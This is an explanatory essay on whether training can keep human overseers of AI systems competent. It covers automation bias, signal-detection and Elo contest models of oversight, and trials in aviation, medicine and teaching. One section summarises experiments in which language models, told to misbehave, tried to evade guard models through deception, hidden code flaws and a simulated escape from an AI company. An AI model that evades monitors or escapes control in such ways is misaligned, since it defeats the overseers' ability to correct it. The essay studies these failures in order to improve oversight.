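# Can training human overseers keep up with capability gains in the AI systems they supervise?

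## What overseeing an AI system demands of a person

A human overseer's job is to watch what an AI system does and to correct, reject or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals and the developers of the most capable models depend on overseers, and the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. But the systems keep improving, and it is far from obvious that training can keep overseers competent to check them.

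A case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada illustrates what overseeing an AI system can involve. An elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure had just arrived by ambulance when the AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not clearing enough fluid, so the routine treatment could cause fluid to build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story from Hart's side. The hospital would not comment, and nobody can know what the fluids would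 have done.

### Four parts of competence

Overruling that alert took several things that are easy to lump together.

Hart needed subject knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field in which the AI system works. In this case, Hart had to know that a patient on dialysis may not cope with a large volume of fluid.

Overseer literacy is knowledge of how the AI system works, where it fails and how to check it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that clinical models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out much of what matters, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A nurse who understands this knows which mistakes to expect from an alert and to look for them at the bedside.

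An overseer also has to stay attentive for hours, even when most checks turn up nothing. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one.

Finally, an overseer needs the time and authority to intervene. Hart had only partial authority, because he could refuse an order but needed a physician to replace it with a better one.

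Training can build subject knowledge slowly and overseer literacy probably faster, since there is less to learn. It can also teach habits that support attention, but it cannot remove the physiological limits on attention. It cannot give overseers time or authority, because the employer controls those. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish human factors (knowledge, skills, motivation) from organisational ones (available time, resources, clear responsibilities). They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

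*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives two examples of this kind of organisational problem, which more training would do little to solve. In a Canadian survey, many judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting behaviour, but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. Physicians who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, may be flagged as "overprescribers", which puts their reputation and even their licence at risk.

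How much competence an overseer needs depends on the job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs, from least to most difficult. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In what they call synergy, the person rejects bad output and accepts good output so reliably that the pair does better than either alone. Several people may also share the work. With an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, one radiologist may correct a single report while a senior colleague audits diagnoses and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. The safety officer needs a good deal of overseer literacy but may need less knowledge of radiology.

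### Automation bias and its relatives

The best-known failure of human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, instead of checking for oneself. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot gave no alert, even though the altimeter is in plain view.

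The same paper distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the person never checks evidence that was easily available. The paper's example is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without the software. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

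In strong automation bias, a person takes in evidence that contradicts the machine and follows the machine anyway. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. In 38 of those 67, or about 7% of all assisted estimates, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

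This may not be bias. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has found the tool accurate in the past has some reason to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how reliable the tool actually is, whatever the user's confidence. That seems right as a definition, but the other 29 of the 67 cases, in which switching to the AI's figure improved accuracy, matter more for training. Pathologists who never switched would have avoided 38 errors but lost 29 improvements. They needed a way to judge when switching would help, and a general warning about automation bias does not provide one.

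People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people discount a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Training that makes overseers suspicious of everything may only replace excessive trust with algorithm aversion.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. It overlaps heavily with weak automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. Roughly, complacency describes how little a person monitors the system, and automation bias describes the decisions that follow. Neither term fits someone with an impossible workload. An analyst who has a few seconds per case cannot make use of contrary evidence, and the resulting errors come from a lack of time and authority.

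Two other terms describe what can happen to skills over months and years. Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill while a person is not using it. Deskilling occurs when people lose a skill, or trainees never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers in industrial automation have long asked why people are poor supervisors of reliable machines. The classic treatment, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), discusses process plants and flight decks, but most of its argument also applies to overseeing AI systems.

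Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

Knowledge, like manual skill, depends on practice. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge therefore doubted the value of classroom instruction without practical exercises, because operators would not understand much of it and would remember even less. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person monitoring an automated plant who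 has to step in within a minute has no such picture.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

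Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no obvious basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". Today's argument that overseer training loses its point once models surpass experts descends from hers.

The irony that matters most for training is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in it, because operators get no practice at handling faults when a plant almost never fails. The 1983 operators who monitored automated plants had once controlled plants manually, and they relied on skills that their successors would never have the chance to acquire. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, with the emphasis on general strategies because nobody can rehearse an unknown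 fault.

The paper is short, and its argument rests on other people's studies. It does not measure how quickly an operator's skills fade or how much practice would preserve them. Its machines were also quite different from today's. They followed rules written by an engineer, so in principle there was a correct behaviour to compare them with, which overseers of a modern AI model often lack.

### The oversight gap

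Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way of keeping accounts on all this. Their subject is AI research itself, where companies increasingly hand the coding and the experiments to AI systems, but their terms work elsewhere. People have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The quantity to worry about is the oversight gap:

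oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out oversight capacity because having it doesn't guarantee using it. A company may employ excellent reviewers and still skip the review to save money. Training increases the expertise that makes up part of oversight capacity, but it doesn't add working hours.

Automation could narrow the gap. If AI systems take over routine coding, researchers will have more time for checking, though they may spend it building more capable models, which would increase the need for checking again. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and can be monitored more continuously than any human employee would tolerate. Automated tools may oversee some work better or more cheaply than people can. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes.

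It could also widen the gap. Chan and colleagues give reasons for this, several of which would have been familiar to Bainbridge. Researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding that lets them find errors, and companies may employ fewer of them. Results may become harder to follow, for instance because they use novel mathematics, and errors may become harder to notice. Demand for oversight also rises, because automated researchers produce more work per hour for people to review, and each decision carries higher stakes if it can lead to a larger jump in capability.

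The authors do not claim to know which of these possibilities will prevail. They propose metrics to find out, and the most direct is the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received.

### Three speeds

Whether training can keep up is then a comparison of how fast models improve, how fast people learn and how fast they forget.

The most detailed evidence on how fast the models are improving comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index have grown 1.9 times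 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The baseline rate of progress was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% across the industry's best models to April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period.

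The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not tell us much about messier work. A doubling in the pace of improvement also does not mean that oversight gets harder twice as fast. A better model may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to catch, and the benchmark index does not measure that trade-off.

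Even on the low estimates, AI systems are improving quickly compared with the time it takes to train a person. An American radiologist typically spends four years in medical school and about five more in postgraduate training. A student who started in the autumn of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, would finish in about 2032. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a human about 4 minutes. By February 2026, when the student was in third year, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human 12 hours.

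This student's subject knowledge, such as how kidneys work, keeps its value when the models change, even if a model comes to have more of it. Overseer literacy takes less time to acquire but goes out of date, since a new model may fail in different places from the old one. Attention gets harder to sustain as failures become rarer.

A specialist who moves from doing the work to supervising it starts to lose some of the skill that made their supervision valuable. This happens whether or not the models improve, so part of any training goes to maintaining existing skill.

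## Formal models of overseers falling behind or keeping up

Two kinds of formal model quantify whether overseers can keep up. One treats oversight as a contest in which the overseer's chance of success depends on the skill gap between overseer and system, so the overseer loses ground as the system gets stronger. The other treats it as detection, in which the overseer has to find the bad outputs among many good ones. Here the overseer's warnings can become nearly worthless simply because the system makes fewer mistakes.

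### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built the contest model on Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The player who tries to stop misbehaviour is the Guard, and the player who tries to get away with it is the Houdini. If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

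p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight task. Each player also has a general ability, g, and the model links the two with a line in three pieces. Below some minimum ability, g₁, extra ability makes no difference, because the player cannot play at all (a toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter toddler). Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂ it is flat again, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. In the middle stretch,

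skill = starting skill + m × (g − g₁)

The slope m is the number of points of task skill that a player gains for each point of general ability. Guard and Houdini have separate slopes, m_G and m_H. If the Guard's general ability grows by Δ_G and the Houdini's by Δ_H, the Houdini's lead changes by

m_H × Δ_H − m_G × Δ_G

When both sides improve equally, the Guard keeps up as long as its slope is at least as steep as the Houdini's. But a human overseer's general ability barely changes from year to year, so the second term is close to zero and the Houdini's lead grows by about m_H × Δ_H. The model does not include training, but the natural way to add it is as a direct increase in E_G, because training makes the overseer better at this job without raising their general ability.

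An invented example shows how much the slope matters. An overseer and a system start out equal. Training adds 100 points to the overseer's skill, once, and the system gains 200 points of general ability a year. The overseer's chance of success is then:

| | System's slope is 1 | System's slope is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 64% | 64% |
| One year later | 36% | 61% |
| Two years later | 15% | 58.5% |

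The system's gains cancel the benefit of the training in six months if the slope is 1, and in five years if it is 0.1. In general, training worth T points lasts T / (m_H × r) years, where r is the system's yearly gain in general ability. With a slope of 1, an overseer could keep up by gaining another 100 points every six months, but nothing in the model implies that a fourth course would add as much as the first.

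Like the other figures, the 200 points a year is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on the choice of scale. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top rating was 1,503 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Arena (2026) listed a top rating of 1,527 on 22 November, a rise of 24 points in about eight months. At that pace, even with a slope of 1, the 100 points gained from training would last nearly three years.

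This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Arena's voters judge everyday chat, where recent progress may hardly show. On Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities, the best models have advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the newer step-by-step reasoning. Neither number is much use to an overseer without a slope measured on the same scale, because the relevant quantity is the product m_H × r, the yearly growth in the system's skill at the task in hand.

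### What happened when language models played

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from four games in which every player, including every Guard, was a language model.

One game was Mafia, a party game in which five villagers (the Guards) try to work out through discussion which player is secretly killing them. More capable models played both roles better, but greater capability improved detection more than deception.

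In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and another model judged. The judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed flat, which is the most encouraging result in the paper. The paper describes the debaters' lack of improvement as expected, because debate is adversarial. Presumably a more persuasive debater gains little against an equally persuasive opponent. The pattern held on three of four sets of questions, with only 20 questions in each. On the fourth, the judges barely improved either.

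A game of auditing computer code for hidden flaws showed the opposite pattern. The Houdini's performance rose steeply with ability, while the Guard's hardly changed. More capable Houdinis were more likely to produce flaws that worked, but their flaws were no harder to spot. In the last game, a simulated escape from an AI company, the Guards improved with ability and the Houdinis did not. A third model decided what happened in this game, and the researchers tried changing the rules to make stronger Houdinis do better, with little success.

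The slopes evidently depend on how the task is set up. An employer who can choose a setup that gives the system a shallow slope, such as having two systems argue, may gain more from doing so than from any amount of training overseers.

The paper also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. When the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code auditing and 9.4% for the escape game. These figures are calculated from the fitted lines, using the best number of steps for each game. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so even 13.5%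 reflects some skill.

If a person is the first link in such a chain, training that person has a limited effect. For example, a hypothetical chain of three steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 51% of the time. Training that raises the human step to 95% raises the total to 61%, and a perfect human could raise it only to 64%.

These slopes are not reliable estimates for people. The models had Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, well below today's best, and they misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Weak models are also poor stand-ins for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate but mostly failed to help weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, with model judges on code and logic tasks,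 debate helped only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. The second condition, at least, is a habit that a training course could plausibly teach people.

### Oversight as detection

Most overseers review a stream of outputs, the great majority of them fine, and decide which ones to flag, rather than taking part in a contest that ends in a win or a loss. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this work with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise.

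Suppose each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the overseer flags an output. An overseer can catch more errors by becoming more sensitive or by lowering the threshold, but lowering the threshold also means flagging more correct outputs.

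Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to flag.

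A good overseer, such as one who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, would have a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experienced teachers checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

The third ingredient is the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Here is what happens to the good overseer over 10,000 outputs as the system improves:

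| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | about 500 | under 2% |

The overseer is as competent in the last row as in the first, but in the last row about 98 in 100 flags are false alarms, and whoever follows them up will be tempted to stop looking. The nurse who estimated that half of his hospital's alerts were false positives gave a rate between those in the first two rows.

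To bring the share of flags that are correct back up to 64% at the lowest error rate, training would have to cut the overseer's false alarms from 5% to about 0.045%, or one in 2,200 correct outputs, while the overseer still caught 80% of errors. That means raising d′ from 2.5 to about 4.2, a gain of 1.7. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts half an hour of training in telling AI-generated images from photographs, and their d′ rose by 0.36, much less than the gain needed here. Longer training might well do more, and spotting fake images is a different job from checking an AI system's work.

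The available evidence also limits an overseer's sensitivity, however skilled the overseer is. Gaube and colleagues, who describe monitoring in the same terms, point out that the relevant cues have to be accessible and arrive in time.

### The threshold moves

The table assumes that the overseer still catches 80% of errors however rare they become, but people probably catch a smaller share of rare errors. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a 2013 study of breast screening, reports the same pattern. When 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that readers found when 50% of cases had it.

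*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers shifted no less than novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. All of this evidence comes from visual search, so someone doing a different kind of task, such as checking a legal brief, may behave differently.

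Becoming more reluctant is not necessarily a mistake. The standard rule for the best threshold says to flag an output when the evidence for an error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(1 − b)/b × (value of leaving correct work alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

where b is the base rate of errors. When b falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first factor rises from 9 to 999, so the overseer should demand 111 times stronger evidence before flagging anything, unless misses have become correspondingly more costly. For typing errors that is sensible. For an error that could kill a patient, the cost of a miss can justify a low threshold even when errors are very rare, and then the employer has to pay someone to investigate hundreds of false alarms.

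The best threshold also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. According to a signal-detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral attitude to AI advice works best when the two are equally accurate, and a person advised by a more accurate AI should lean towards accepting. So an overseer who learned the right degree of suspicion for one model may be too suspicious of a more accurate successor.

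The interface can move the threshold without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, although accuracy was the same. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no different. This suggests teaching more subject knowledge will not correct a threshold that has drifted.

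Language models that check other models' work have thresholds too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that five models caught nearly every planted error, whatever explanation came with it. But as the explanation described the supposed checks at greater length, the share of correct answers that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) observes that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It proposes mixing in true but surprising statements and also scoring false alarms. Otherwise, a training course can appear to succeed by making people flag everything.

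In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, immediate feedback on every item made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people label images of blood cells, one-fifth of which were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice items with feedback were cancerous, rather than one-fifth.

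Adding overseers may not help. Epping and colleagues reanalysed earlier data in which one cell in ten was cancerous. The average person missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting corrects errors when most people are right, but here most people were making the same mistake.

### Fitting the models to people

Both models assume that the overseer never tires and that checking uses no time or other resources. The contest model also assumes that a single number describes a player's skill at a task and that the AI system is trying to win, whereas many AI errors are honest mistakes. It keeps an overseer's rating fixed, regardless of fatigue during a long shift or anything learned from earlier cases. Signal detection theory covers honest mistakes and accounts for how harmful misses and false alarms are. But its usual form treats sensitivity as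 constant and does not predict how sensitivity will change when the AI system changes.

That last omission could matter a lot. Suppose a new model makes fewer errors but the remaining ones are subtler, so the good overseer's d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.5 while the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The overseer then catches 44% of errors instead of 80%, and at a 1% error rate, only 8% of the flags are correct.

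*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds cost and skill decay. The cost of a human check depends on the checker's wage, how long feedback takes and the checker's skill, which depreciates partly because fewer juniors learn the work. The paper assumes that AI labour grows like industrial output while human oversight remains limited, so the share of work that people can verify falls to zero in the long run. This conclusion is largely built into the assumptions, because any limited quantity becomes a negligible share of one that grows without limit. It doesn't show how soon the share becomes too small, which is the practical question. The paper also warns that if an AI checker fails in the same ways as the system it checks, using it can make the numbers look stable while hidden errors accumulate.

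The missing parameters can be measured for human overseers. An experimenter could give the same people work from several successive models, on a task with ground truth, meaning a reliable answer that depends on neither the person nor the AI. The decline in their success from one model to the next would give m_H × r without needing a scale of general ability. Training a randomly chosen half of them would measure the effect of training. Retesting everyone months later, after only some had done the work in the meantime, would separate skill decay from learning on the job.

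Converting d′ to Elo points allows a rough comparison of the two models. When an overseer has to pick the better of two outputs, a rise in d′ from 0 to 0.36 raises the chance of success from 50% to about 60%, which is equivalent to a gain of about 70 Elo points. So the 100 points in the invented example are not an absurd amount for a short course to add, at least on a task where people start out close to guessing.

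Measuring an overseer's sensitivity and threshold requires planting errors and counting both hits and false alarms. Counting them hour by hour would reveal fatigue, and timing each check would show how much of the overseer's time it uses. If the test matched a real error rate of 0.1%, an overseer would have to check 50,000 outputs to encounter 50 errors. Planting more errors makes the test feasible, but it also makes people more willing to flag outputs, so they will catch a larger share of errors in the test than at work. Rarity shifts the threshold far more than it changes sensitivity, so an employer could measure sensitivity with many planted errors but would have to measure the threshold at close to the real error rate.

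## Trials that test whether training reduces automation bias

Few experiments have trained one group of overseers, left a comparable group untrained, and counted the machine errors each group missed. The early ones came from aviation research in the 1990s. Most recent trials train everybody or nobody, so they can show that automation bias exists but not how much training reduces it.

### Flight simulators and process control

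*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which students flew short simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

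The first experiment measured the size of the problem by giving the aid to half of the 80 students. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84).

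These students followed the aid's mistakes even though they knew it was fallible. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was about 94%.

In the second experiment, Skitka tested training by giving 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three sets of instructions. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and the second that they had to. The third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, which leads to omission and commission errors, and were taught how to avoid both.

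| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, plus a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson on bias cut commission errors by a third compared with the normal instructions. Telling students to check had no reliable effect. Even the students who took the lesson followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

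Omission errors did not fall. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their instructions. Adding a second crew member did not change the rate of either kind of error, nor did showing half of the students the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their 2000 journal article on the crew experiment.

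It makes sense that the lesson helped with only one kind of error. Someone who has learned to distrust instructions knows to check the gauges when one appears. When an alert fails to appear, nothing prompts a check, so catching the error takes continuous watching, which people do badly for the reasons Bainbridge described.

In a 1998 simulator experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable they made airline pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect on automation bias. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this by looking back through their data, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, so asking overseers afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

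Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants were only told that the aid might fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. People who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked least. Seeing failures in training therefore improved the checking that should prevent commission errors, but the experiment was too small to show whether it made those errors rarer.

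In their 2010 review of this literature, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reduction of a third is still worthwhile when the lesson is so short.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

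A far longer course did not eliminate automation bias either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

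Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the group with planted errors.

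According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Because some physicians never opened the advice and half of the cases contained no planted error, the average effect probably understates the harm from wrong recommendations that physicians read.

The trial shows that automation bias can survive 20 hours of training, but not how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, but had no effect if they would have lost 14. To measure the effect, the researchers would have needed four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without planted errors.

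The trial also had no group working without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, describes the 14-point drop as a comparison with unassisted physicians, but the control group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did better or worse than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such findings as signals that need further testing because they come from single studies or designs that lack a necessary comparison.

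*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in which all 60 physicians completed AI literacy training before being randomly assigned to work with or without an LLM. Diagnostic accuracy was 27.5 points higher in the group with the LLM. The KAUST abstract attributes this gain to the training, but it measures what the LLM added for physicians who were already trained.

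Training may help physicians benefit from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who had not taken such a course scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. This is weak evidence because the two trials used different models and cases, in different countries.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the Qazi trial, arguing that the effect resembles that of any wrong information. An erroneous textbook or a mistaken colleague might have misled the physicians just as badly. If so, a course about the peculiarities of AI may address the wrong problem.

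One way to test this is to give people the same wrong advice under different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, though the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. Teachers could work out the right grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

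When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague settled on grades that were off by 1.4 points on average. The AI label increased that error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, teachers were off by about 1.9 points and the label made no detectable difference, though the estimate was imprecise.

Zwaan and colleagues were mostly right about these teachers. Most of the error occurred no matter who had supposedly suggested the grade, and the AI label made it somewhat worse in one of the two situations. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so some of the error may have had nothing to do with the 5. The objection is weaker for omission errors, because Skitka's students missed events when the aid gave no alert, and a missing alert is not wrong information in the ordinary sense.

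It is not clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, and in their statistical analysis the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human in both situations, though by less when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly justify a decision they had already made.

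If most of the harm comes from seeing a wrong answer, then training should include a habit that protects against wrong answers from any source, such as reaching your own answer before looking at the suggested one. None of these trials tested that habit.

### Professional experience

Years of professional training appear to reduce automation bias more than any short course does. In an experiment summarised by Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating despite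 a wrong suggestion, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

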